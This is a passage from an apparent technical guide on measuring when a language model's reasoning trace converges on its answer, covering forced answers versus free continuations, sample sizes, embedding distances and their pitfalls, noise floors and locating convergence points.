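No averaging rule connects forced answers at one cut with those at the next. The experimenter inserts text that the model didn't choose to write, so a forced answer isn't a sample of how the trace would have continued. In the invented trip example, forced answers recommended the car less often after the first sentence than with no reasoning. Forced answers could show such a fall even when averaged over all possible traces, which is impossible for free continuations.

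The two measurements do have to agree at the end, when the forced answer and the final answer are the same. Zhou and colleagues use this to show that

πₜ − Φₜ = −E[total remaining change in π]

where πₜ is the probability that an answer forced at step t is correct, and Φₜ is the probability that the model ends with a correct answer if it continues. If the forced answer is correct 90% of the time and free continuations 80% (invented numbers), further reasoning must lower the accuracy of forced answers by 10 points on average.

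To measure how often a model loses a correct answer by reasoning further, Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In 379 traces, at least one forced answer was correct by 2,048 tokens. They sampled four free continuations from the first correct point in each of these traces. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

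The losses were concentrated at the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer. Only 47.9% of new continuations from those points reached the correct answer, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. The experiment covers only mathematics, and the largest model in the wider study has 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to other tasks or to larger models.

The two measurements differ more clearly in a second test. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning, in a sentence written as if the model had found an error. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32.2% of the time and repeated the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When the model could continue reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A convergence curve would therefore show a large change here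 if it were made from forced answers, but almost none if it were made from free continuations.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how much the wording of their forcing text, a final-answer heading followed by an opened answer box, affected the results. They closed 160 cut traces without this text and let the model write up to 220 tokens. In 69% of cases it gave no boxed answer, usually because it went back to reasoning. In the rest, the answers with and without the forcing text were both correct or both wrong 85.7% of the time. They conclude in the main text that the wording matters little, but this comparison covers only about 49 cut traces, probably the ones where the model was most ready to answer.

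Zhou and colleagues' results also show that averaging only over unfinished traces can be misleading, a practice Carlon and colleagues avoid. Among traces from the same model that were still running, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because the traces that finished and dropped out were mostly correct. The same pattern appeared in every setting they tested where accuracy among the remaining traces fell.

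### Correct answers reappear more often

If correct and wrong answers settle at different times, a convergence curve for a set of questions will depend on how many the model gets right. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues tested this in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) with five models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. They cut each trace at 75% of its length, had the model continue once from there, and checked whether it reached the original answer again.

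Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Their rates ranged from 45.0% to 95.5%, compared with 14.0% to 61.7% for wrong answers. The gap was largest for Nemotron3-30B on the Brumo 2025 mathematics competition (75.6% against 15.3%) and smallest for Nemotron2-9B on science olympiad questions (45.0% against 37.5%).

Some gap would exist even if the prefix had no influence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over twelve wrong answers. If it restarted from an empty prefix, a correct answer would reappear 40% of the time and any given wrong answer 5% of the time. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap remained on questions where the model was usually wrong, and some of those must have had a wrong answer that was more common than the correct one. The study doesn't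 compare its results with regeneration from an empty prefix, a comparison that would show how much the first three quarters of the trace contribute.

These results also show how late an outcome can settle. With three quarters of the trace already fixed, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced its correct answers to the science olympiad questions only 55.4% of the time and its wrong ones only 14.0%. This gap seems to conflict with Bachmann and colleagues' finding that stability curves were similar for correct and wrong answers. Iwase and colleagues have much broader evidence, since the stability curves come from a few examples with two older models. Where a question has a correct answer, it is safest to plot correct and wrong traces separately.

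Iwase and colleagues use the difference to improve majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. They give more weight to answers that reappear, which matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

### How many samples to draw

If a share p of all possible responses recommends driving, the standard error of an estimate from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true share. The last column below gives the largest share of other responses that is still plausible at the 95% level when every sample agrees.

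| Samples per cut | Standard error at p = 50% | Standard error at p = 90% | Other responses still plausible if all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points | 26% |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 6.7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 3% |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Comparing two cuts is harder because both estimates have errors. With 20 samples at each cut, a change from 50% to 70% is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be noise.

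By the same arithmetic, four identical answers don't show that the model will always keep its answer. If the true risk of losing it were 10%, all four continuations would still keep it 66% of the time. Zhou and colleagues write that the model never loses the answer at the 348 points where all four continuations kept it, but four continuations per point are too few to establish this. The average loss of 3.6 points is more reliable because it comes from over 1,500 continuations.

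The experimenter should also record continuations that reach the token limit without answering. Zhou and colleagues didn't force an answer at the limit in an early version of their experiment. From the 12 points where the original trace ended in a wrong answer, only 16% of continuations gave a correct answer, but 76% ran out of tokens, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished traces. In the later version, which forced an answer at the limit, 47.9% were correct.

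### What it costs

An experiment with 50 questions, one trace per question, 10 cuts per trace and 20 samples per cut produces 10,000 responses. This example assumes invented lengths of 4,200 tokens per trace and 300 per response, with cuts at every 10% of the trace from 0% to 90%.

| Kind of sample | Tokens per sample | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 300 | 3 million |
| Free continuation as long as the removed reasoning | 2,610 on average | 26.1 million |
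| Free continuation as long as a whole trace | 4,500 | 45 million |

The original traces add only 210,000 tokens. The last row is realistic, because models often write at least as much reasoning again after a cut. The experimenter can measure how long the continuations are in a pilot run before setting a budget.

Bachmann and colleagues estimate that free continuations require roughly N × C × T/2 tokens per trace, where N is the number of samples per cut, C the number of cuts and T the length of the trace. With 128 samples at each of 20 cuts, a 4,200-token trace would require about 5.4 million tokens. All samples from one cut share a prefix, so the software can process it once and generate the continuations in parallel.

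Free continuations can use around ten times as many tokens as forced answers. One way to save tokens is to collect forced answers at every cut and add free continuations at a few cuts where the forced answers change.

### Why greedy decoding isn't enough

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. It takes little compute, because it gives one response per prefix, and it avoids random variation between samples. But it can't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. If the share of sampled responses recommending driving rises from 45% to 55%, the greedy answer may switch from train to car, and then stay the same as the share rises to 99%.

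The greedy response may not give the most common recommendation. Suppose the model starts its response with "Take" 40% of the time, "Drive" 35% and "Driving" 25% (invented numbers), and that "Take" always leads to "Take the train". The greedy response recommends the train, although 60% of sampled responses recommend driving.

Zhou and colleagues found that greedy forced answers were on average only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than sampled ones, but the difference can be much larger at individual prefixes. At the 12 points from which the original trace went on to a wrong answer, the greedy forced answer was always correct. When they sampled 16 answers at each of these points, 80% were correct on average, but at two of the points only 38% were, so the model had not reliably reached the correct answers it later lost there.

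Greedy decoding makes free continuations uninformative. If the model wrote the original trace greedily and continues greedily from any prefix, it reproduces the rest of the trace exactly, apart from small numerical differences in the computation, so agreement is 100% at every cut, whatever the model wrote.

### Why one trace per question isn't enough

Drawing many samples from one trace doesn't show what would have happened in another. In the driving example, the next sentence leads to either 90% or 30%. With 100 samples from one trace, the experimenter could measure its figure precisely without learning that the other was possible.

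To estimate an average curve from a fixed number of samples, it is therefore better to spread them over several traces. Suppose the average share recommending driving after that sentence is 60%, and the experimenter has 20 samples to estimate it. The typical error is 31 points with 20 samples from one trace, 16 points with four samples from each of five traces, and 11 points with one sample from each of 20 traces. Finding the convergence point of one particular trace, however, requires many samples at each cut of that trace.

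Zhou and colleagues' results show that a single trace can be misleading. On 10 of 367 harder MATH-500 problems, the first trace reached a correct answer early and then lost it. When they ran four new traces on each of those 10 problems, this happened again on only three. They then ran eight new traces on each of the 367 problems and found the same loss in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. Ten problems accounted for 40% of those 100 traces, so some problems are more prone to it than others.

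For this reason, the 10,000 responses in the cost example aren't 10,000 independent observations. They come from 50 questions, and any error estimate for the average curve has to treat the question as the unit. A common method is to draw 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, recompute the average curve, and repeat this many times to see how much the curve varies.

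## Comparing sampled texts with embeddings

Sampling produces one set of responses from each cut and another from the full trace. The next step is to measure how much two sets differ in meaning.

### What to embed

The embedding model should receive only the newly sampled response. If it also receives the reasoning before the response, the texts being compared share everything up to the cut. The shared part grows as the cut moves later, so similarity rises even if the responses never change.

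We can estimate how much shared reasoning raises the similarity of two texts with a simplified model, in which a text's embedding is the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by length. Suppose two 300-token responses have a similarity of 0, and each is preceded by the same reasoning, whose embedding is at right angles to both of theirs. If the reasoning makes up a share w of each full text, the similarity of the full texts is w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

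| Shared reasoning, in tokens | Share of each text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 300 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 900 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 2,700 | 90% | 0.99 |

The two responses are equally different in every row.

Embedding models also have a length limit, and software usually drops any text beyond it. Bogdan and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model with a 256-token limit, which was enough because they embedded single sentences. But two texts that share their first 256 tokens would get identical embeddings, however different their endings. Even without the prefix, a 300-token response would lose its last 44 tokens, which may contain the recommendation.

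Free continuations also contain new reasoning. It needs its own embedding, because two continuations can reason differently and still give the same advice.

### Similarity within and between sets

Three averages describe two sets of responses:

- W₁ is the average cosine similarity between two different responses from the cut.
- W₂ is the same average for responses from the full trace.
- B is the average similarity between a response from the cut and one from the full trace.

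If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between the two sets' mean embeddings is

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

Suppose W₁ is 0.86, W₂ is 0.90 and B is 0.85 (invented numbers). Then D = 0.86 + 0.90 − 1.70 = 0.06. If B were 0.88, D would be 0, because responses from different sets would be as similar, on average, as responses from the same set.

A similarity of 0.85 therefore means little until we know how similar the responses within each set are. Its meaning also depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded hundreds of thousands of Reddit comments with three models. Random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa-v3, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet. A similarity of 0.85 would be below average for random comments with DeBERTa-v3 and far above average with mpnet.

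W₁ and W₂ exclude pairs of a response with itself, which always have a similarity of 1. With 20 responses in each set, including them would raise W₁ by 0.14/20 = 0.007 and W₂ by 0.10/20 = 0.005, so D would be 0.012 too high at every cut. Excluding these pairs makes the estimate of D correct on average, but it can be negative in small samples, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out. Negative values should stay in the data, since replacing them with zero would bias the average upward. For the true averages, D is zero only when W₁, W₂ and B are equal, so the example with 0.86, 0.90 and 0.88 must come from sampling error.

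Because D is a squared distance, it shrinks quickly as the sets approach each other. If every response is one of two fixed texts, and the share recommending the car differs by q between the sets, D is q² times its value for a complete switch (q = 1). In the invented trip example, 45% of forced answers recommended the car after sentence 3, 97% after sentence 4 and 100% at the end. Between sentences 3 and 4, D falls from 30% of its value for a complete switch to 0.09%, so the last three points are practically invisible on the plot. Plotting the square root of D restores the proportions, but the square root isn't defined for negative estimates.

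The averaging argument from the previous section also applies to D for free continuations, so under the same conditions, the expected value of D can't rise as the cut moves later. This isn't guaranteed for forced answers.

### What a comparison of averages misses

Two sets of responses can have nearly the same mean embedding even when the responses themselves differ. Suppose half the responses from a cut recommend the train and half recommend the car, while every response from the full trace says either is fine. If the train and car responses have a similarity of 0.9, and the embedding of "either is fine" points exactly halfway between them, D is only 0.0006. It would be 0.2 if every response had switched from train to car.

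Energy distance detects this change much better. It uses ordinary distances between embeddings instead of squared ones:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between sets) − (average distance within set 1) − (average distance within set 2)

In the example, this gives 0.23 for the change to "either is fine" and 0.89 for the complete switch. The first change is now 25% as large as the second, whereas with D it was 0.3%.

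A kernel two-sample test replaces cosine similarity in the formula for D with another similarity function, called a kernel. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives its unbiased estimate, which also leaves out self-pairs. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that for kernels called characteristic, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes how energy distance belongs to the same family.

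These measures require no new samples or embeddings, so an experimenter can compute them alongside D. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses energy distance on embedded responses to detect whether the model behind an online service has changed. But texts with identical distributions of embeddings may still differ in meaning, because the embedding model may give two different meanings almost the same vector.

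### The noise floor and an upper reference

The noise floor is how much two sets of responses to the same full trace differ by chance. If the curve uses 50 responses per cut, the experimenter samples 100 from the full trace, splits them at random into two sets of 50 and calculates D between the sets. Repeating the split 1,000 times gives a range of values that sampling alone can produce. The 95th percentile of these values is a reasonable floor, since a cut whose responses followed the same distribution as the full trace's would exceed it about 5% of the time.

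The halves need to be the same size as the sets on the curve. When two distributions are the same, the error in D is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of responses per set, so the floor for 20 responses per set is about 2.5 times the floor for 50. The floor also differs between questions, because some allow more varied responses. Splitting the 100 responses repeatedly can't reveal a recommendation that the sample missed. A recommendation that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 responses.

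A permutation test uses the same idea at a single cut. The experimenter mixes the responses from the cut with those from the full trace, then repeatedly divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with a distance at least as large as the original distance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this test to compare responses to an original prompt and a modified one. A high p-value doesn't prove that the two sets are the same, which matters when placing the convergence point.

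With enough samples, these tests also detect differences that don't matter, such as a new opening phrase. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) therefore treats the effects of semantically irrelevant changes to a prompt as part of the noise. For a convergence curve, the experimenter could reword the question without changing its meaning, keep the full trace, and measure how far the responses move. A smaller distance on the curve may be real but has little practical importance.

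The scale also needs an upper end. One option is the distance between full-trace responses to different questions, but these differ mostly in topic, so a curve needs a second reference made from responses to the same question with opposite conclusions. Suppose the distance between responses to different questions is 0.50 and the noise floor is 0.01 (invented numbers). A D of 0.06 is then about a tenth of the way up the scale. But if a complete change of recommendation on the same question gives a D of only 0.08, then 0.06 would mean that about 87% of the responses had changed, since 0.87² × 0.08 ≈ 0.06.

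### Opposite conclusions in similar words

Researchers have for some time questioned what cosine similarity measures. Liu and Shu cite 2024 work by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showing that cosine values depend on training choices unrelated to closeness in meaning. More recent studies measure specific failures, and negation is the best documented.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with its negation. With the embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5, the sentence's similarity was 0.94 to the negation and 0.82 to the paraphrase, even though people had rated the paraphrase almost identical in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.98 between a long sentence about scholarship funding and the same sentence with "not" inserted, using another model, SONAR.

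In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a working system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm if similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. The system did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

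Word overlap is part of the problem. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's material, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full restatements about 6%. Reversals moved the embedding less than these restatements did in all 180 cases. When Frias compared texts with similar word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

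Some embedding models can detect reversals. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a random pair with opposite meanings, where 0.5 is chance. At matched overlap, the two best of Frias's nine configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90. The audited system's configuration scored near chance on a similar comparison, at 0.44 and 0.54 on two tasks. The evidence is limited, with ten pairs per condition labelled by one person, but it suggests that the choice of embedding model matters a lot.

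Convergence curves are especially prone to this problem because one model writes all the responses to a question, often in the same style, so a change from train to car may alter only a few words. But D compares whole sets, which can reveal a difference too small to notice in a single pair. If every response changed from "withhold" to "administer" and nothing else varied, D would be 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08 and the noise floor would be zero. The reversal would show up on the curve, but a rewording that kept the meaning could produce a larger D.

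### Numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, "Who owns over 15% of the company?" had the answers "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". A model got a question right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one.

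Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The format of the numbers affected accuracy considerably, as these results for three models show.

| Numbers used | MiniLM-L6 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers from 1 to 999 | 50.6% | 53.7% | 52.1% |
| Four-digit integers | 50.4% | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| One-digit percentages, such as 8% | 51.4% | 69.9% | 66.6% |
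| Decimals such as 0.8 | 51.4% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

The two larger models, both built from language models, did much better on short decimals and percentages but hardly better than chance on larger integers.

This task is harder than what a convergence curve requires, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while D only requires the vector to move consistently when the number changes. D might therefore still detect a change from £110 to £120 despite the low scores, but the scores do show that a text's embedding can get closer to another without its number getting closer to the right one. When the main content of a response is a price, dose or date, extracting the number and comparing it directly is safer.

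### Length and format

Response length often changes with where the reasoning is cut, as it did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. If embeddings depend on length, the curve may show the responses getting shorter instead of the advice settling.

Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with mpnet. BGE and mpnet were both trained to compare sentences, so this kind of training alone doesn't prevent similarity from rising with length.

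An earlier study by Liu found that conservative comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to liberal ones. To test whether length explained this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month. This removed the original content but reproduced 81% of the reported difference.

The same test works for convergence curves. The experimenter replaces each response with one of similar length from a pool covering other questions and truncation points, then redraws the curve. If the new curve falls and flattens where the original did, the original may largely reflect length. Comparing only responses of similar length also helps. Liu and Shu calculate D separately in five length groups and average the results, but this works only if both sets have responses in each group. If early responses are all much longer than later ones, the experimenter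 has to compare a short part of each, such as the recommendation.

Not every model shows a strong length effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts and found no embedding coordinate that correlated strongly with length. Many weak correlations could still add up to a large effect, so cutting the same texts to different lengths is a more direct test. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the real cause may be changes of topic within longer texts, because the embedding blends their different parts together. To separate the two explanations, it lengthens some texts with repeated sentences and others with unrelated ones. Either cause can make a convergence curve misleading, because longer responses usually cover more points.

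Format can also affect the result. In Deng and colleagues' test, average accuracy varied by up to 12 percentage points depending on how the numbers were written. Converting all responses to plain text with consistent number formats removes some of this variation. If early responses are bulleted lists and later ones are paragraphs, the experimenter should check how much the change in format alone shifts the embeddings.

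To remove what all embeddings have in common, researchers often subtract their overall mean and rescale each result to length 1, which can make comparisons less accurate. Liu and Shu tried this on stories from an experiment in which writers with an AI-suggested idea had produced more similar stories than writers without one. The correction reversed this effect with all three embedding models, because rescaling exaggerated small differences among the stories closest to the mean. Subtracting the mean without rescaling leaves D unchanged.

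### Testing the embedding model first

Since performance varies so much between models, the experimenter should test the chosen model on texts like those in the experiment. Frias's design varies meaning and wording separately. The example below applies it to the sentence "Take the car, because it costs £10 less than the train."

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Take the car, as it costs £10 less than the train. | Driving would save the four of you a tenner. |
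| Opposite meaning | Take the train, because it costs £10 less than the car. | Rail would leave your group £10 better off. |

The opposite sentence with similar wording has exactly the same words as the original in a different order. Within each column, the sentence with the same meaning should have a higher similarity to the original. Comparing the top right cell with the bottom left would mostly test word overlap.

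A useful test set includes several kinds of change. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists three that alter meaning but keep most of the words: attaching a description to a different thing, swapping who does what to whom, and adding or moving a negation. The experimenter can also change numbers, weaken obligations, and include edits to length and format that should not affect the meaning. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) similarly compares negations with inserted noise terms.

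The test should then compare sets instead of pairs, because the curve compares sets. The experimenter can split 100 full-trace responses in half, reverse the recommendation in some of the responses in one half, and calculate D between the halves. Increasing the share of reversed responses in that half from 10% to 100% shows how many must change before D rises above the noise floor. The result at 100% is also the second upper reference described earlier. Making only harmless edits to one half shows how often the measure reacts to irrelevant changes.

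Someone other than the measure's designer should write some of the test texts. Frias tried to correct for word overlap with a rule that combined overlap and cosine similarity. Frias set the rule on one collection of texts, then tested it unchanged on two others. Its balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.75 on the project's own test texts but only 0.53 on texts written in a separate session. If an embedding model fails the test, a version with further training may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained mpnet on examples of negation and hedging that a language model generated. A model trained further in this way needs the same test before use.

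### Grouping responses by meaning

Another approach groups answers by meaning and compares the sizes of the groups. Farquhar and colleagues do this in their work on semantic entropy, which builds on an earlier paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A language model or a smaller model trained to recognize entailment checks for this. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula used earlier for next-token probabilities to the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all answers mean the same thing.

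Semantic entropy alone can't show convergence, because it measures disagreement within one set of responses. If every response from a cut recommends the train and every response from the full trace recommends the car, both sets have zero entropy. The experimenter has to group the responses from both sets together by meaning, then compare each group's share of the two sets. If 60% of responses from the cut and 95% from the full trace recommend the car, the difference is 35 percentage points, which is easier to interpret than a D of 0.06.

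Mutual entailment works best for short answers. "Drive" and "Drive, since everyone fits in the car" give the same advice, but only the second entails the other, so requiring entailment in both directions puts them in different groups. Nearly every long response could end up in its own group. Entailment models also make mistakes. The one Frias used in place of cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.83 on the project's own test texts but 0.53 on the separately written ones.

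The experimenter can also use a language model as a judge, asking it whether two responses recommend the same thing and telling it to ignore differences in the supporting reasons. Judging every pair takes many calls. Having the judge extract the recommendation from each response takes only one call per response, and the experimenter can then count how many responses give each recommendation. The judge should be tested on the same pairs as an embedding model, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

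### Filtering and clustering reasoning steps

Researchers also use embeddings to compare individual steps of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know how much each sentence affects the final answer, so they had the model continue 100 times from just before it. The model often wrote the same idea again in other words, and those continuations reveal little about what happens without the sentence. They therefore kept only continuations whose new sentence had a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original. They compared the answers that followed with the answers when the original sentence stayed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

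KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is its probability after the original one. As an invented example, if the model recommends the car 90% of the time after the original sentence and 50% of the time after a different one, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

This changed which sentences appeared important. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effect with filtered continuations, probably because the model usually carries out the same calculations once it has chosen a plan. The main results come from 20 traces on ten mathematics problems, and results from a second model were similar.

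The filter's weaknesses also matter for convergence curves. The threshold of 0.8 was the median similarity in the data, so about half of all replacements counted as different regardless of what they meant. Bogdan and colleagues used the embedding model MiniLM-L6, which was close to chance on Deng and colleagues' number test. This is a concern when the sentences contain calculations. They also warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses another embedding model but keeps a median threshold. It also checks whether the removed idea returns later in the trace, which a filter on the next sentence alone would miss.

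Clustering extends the comparison to hundreds of traces for the same question, which some researchers collectively call a global chain of thought. Each cluster should contain steps that express the same idea in different words, so that each trace can be represented as a path from cluster to cluster. Merging any two similar steps can put steps with little in common in the same cluster, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. It is safer to require every pair of steps in a cluster to be similar and have a language model decide borderline cases.

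In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) choose the number of clusters rather than a distance threshold, because small changes to the threshold can drastically alter the clusters. They group traces by final answer before clustering their embeddings, so two traces with different answers never end up in the same cluster, however similar their wording.

The same order works for convergence curves. The experimenter first sorts responses by recommendation, using extracted labels or a judge, and plots how each recommendation's share changes. The experimenter then uses embeddings to compare only responses that make the same recommendation, to detect changes in the reasons, conditions or details.

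## Finding the convergence point on the curve

The convergence point is the earliest cut at which the distance is within the noise floor and stays there for every later cut. The table below shows an invented curve for one trace, based on 50 forced answers at each of six cuts. The average similarity among the full-trace responses, W₂, is 0.90, so the distance is D = W₁ + 0.90 − 2B. The noise floor is 0.02.

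| Cut | Similarity within the cut's responses (W₁) | Similarity to full-trace responses (B) | Distance (D) | Within the noise floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.22 | No |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.20 | No |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.16 | No |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |

The curve first drops below the floor at 40%, but it doesn't stay there until 80%, so the convergence point is 80%. In the trip example, the reasoning might point to the car at the 40% cut, to the train at the 60% cut because a railcard discount seems to make it cheaper, and back to the car at the 80% cut because the discount doesn't apply. A response from the 60% cut would have given different advice, so the reasoning after 40% still mattered.

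The convergence point can only be identified after the model has finished writing. The curve looks as settled at 40% as it does at 80%, and only the later cuts distinguish the two. The distance also depends on responses to the full trace, which don't exist until the trace ends. A rule that stops a model early can't use either the later cuts or the full-trace responses.

Six cuts show only that the last change happened between 60% and 80%. The experimenter should report that interval or add cuts inside it.

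### How the noise floor moves the convergence point

Too few samples make a model appear to converge early. The floor is roughly proportional to 1/n, so with four responses per cut instead of 50 it would be about 0.25. Every distance in the table is below that, so the experimenter would conclude that the model had converged before it started reasoning.

Using too many cuts can place the convergence point too late. With the floor at the 95th percentile, each cut after the true convergence point has a 5% chance of exceeding the floor. With 20 such cuts, the chance that at least one does is about 64% if they are independent, and a single false alarm near the end moves the measured convergence point there. Using the 99.75th percentile reduces this chance to about 5%. Another remedy is to draw new responses at any isolated cut that exceeds the floor and check whether the difference remains.

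A real change can also produce a distance within the noise floor. Suppose a complete switch from train to car would give a D of 0.25. Since D grows with the square of the share of responses that differ, a D of 0.02 would mean that 28% of them had a different recommendation. To claim convergence, the experimenter should choose the largest change that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for D lies below the value that change would produce. A limit of 10% of responses corresponds to a D of 0.0025, and getting the noise floor that low would take about 400 responses per cut, so counting recommendations directly is usually more practical.

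### Why average curves mislead

Researchers often average curves over many traces, which can hide the shape of the individual curves. Suppose forced answers agree with the final answer 50% of the time until one point in each trace, and 100% of the time afterwards. If that point is equally likely to fall anywhere, 60% of traces have passed it by 60% of their length, and average agreement there is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, although no individual trace is ever at 80%. Each trace makes all its progress in one step, but the average curve is a straight line from 50% to 100%, which suggests steady progress.

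The average curve also gives a misleading convergence point. It comes within two percentage points of full agreement only at 96% of the length, although half the traces converged before the midpoint. It is better to find each trace's convergence point and report the distribution of these points, along with a sample of individual curves. In this example, the median is 50% of the length, and 80% of the points lie between 10% and 90%.

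Traces that never change need their own category in that distribution. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that in about half of its multiple-choice examples, the forced answer at every step matched the answer given without reasoning. Counting these traces as converging at 0% would lower the median and hide when the other traces settle.

Studies differ on how abruptly real traces settle. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* measured the confidence of gpt-oss-20b's forced answers after each sentence on MATH-500. Most values were close to either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace. The largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. But the study kept only traces in which reasoning improved the answer and raised confidence in the correct one by at least 0.5, which excluded curves with little overall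 change.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 50 free continuations from every step of a trace. They called a climb in an answer's probability sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it. When Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode and ended with a wrong answer, the probability of that answer climbed gradually in 59% of traces and suddenly in 24%. With thinking off, sudden climbs were more common, at 48% to 56% across three model sizes.

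Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. A forced answer can change as soon as a result appears in the text, even if free continuations had been heading toward that result for some time. The thinking traces in Du and colleagues' study also had hundreds of steps, so each step was a smaller part of the trace.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also describes settling as gradual. In its grid-world task, the average probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. An average could rise like this even if every decision switched abruptly. The model's preferred action also changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, which is better evidence of gradual settling, although some of these changes may have been between two nearly tied actions.

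### Uncertainty in the convergence point

The error estimate should come from resampling whole questions, as with the average curve. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* similarly resamples whole runs through the grid, since its 1,276 decisions come from only 95 runs.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, show how uncertain the convergence point can be. They closed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. They then looked for the smallest limit from which accuracy stayed at or above 95% of its level without these limits. For 200 MATH-500 problems the result was 256 tokens, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 256 to 4,096, the entire range they tested. For 200 grade-school problems the interval ran only from 256 to 512.

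Even the lower figure may not mean that 256 tokens of reasoning were enough. The limit covered only the reasoning block, so the model could have kept reasoning in its response. Koh and colleagues found that a larger model of the same type did this.

For a single trace, the experimenter can resample the responses at each cut with replacement and recompute the convergence point. The calculation should leave out pairs of copies of the same response, because they would raise W₁ and W₂ just as comparing responses with themselves would. In the worked example, the distance of 0.16 at 60% is far above the floor and would stay above it in nearly every resample. If the distance at 80% were 0.019, many resamples would move the convergence point to 100%.

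### Detecting change points

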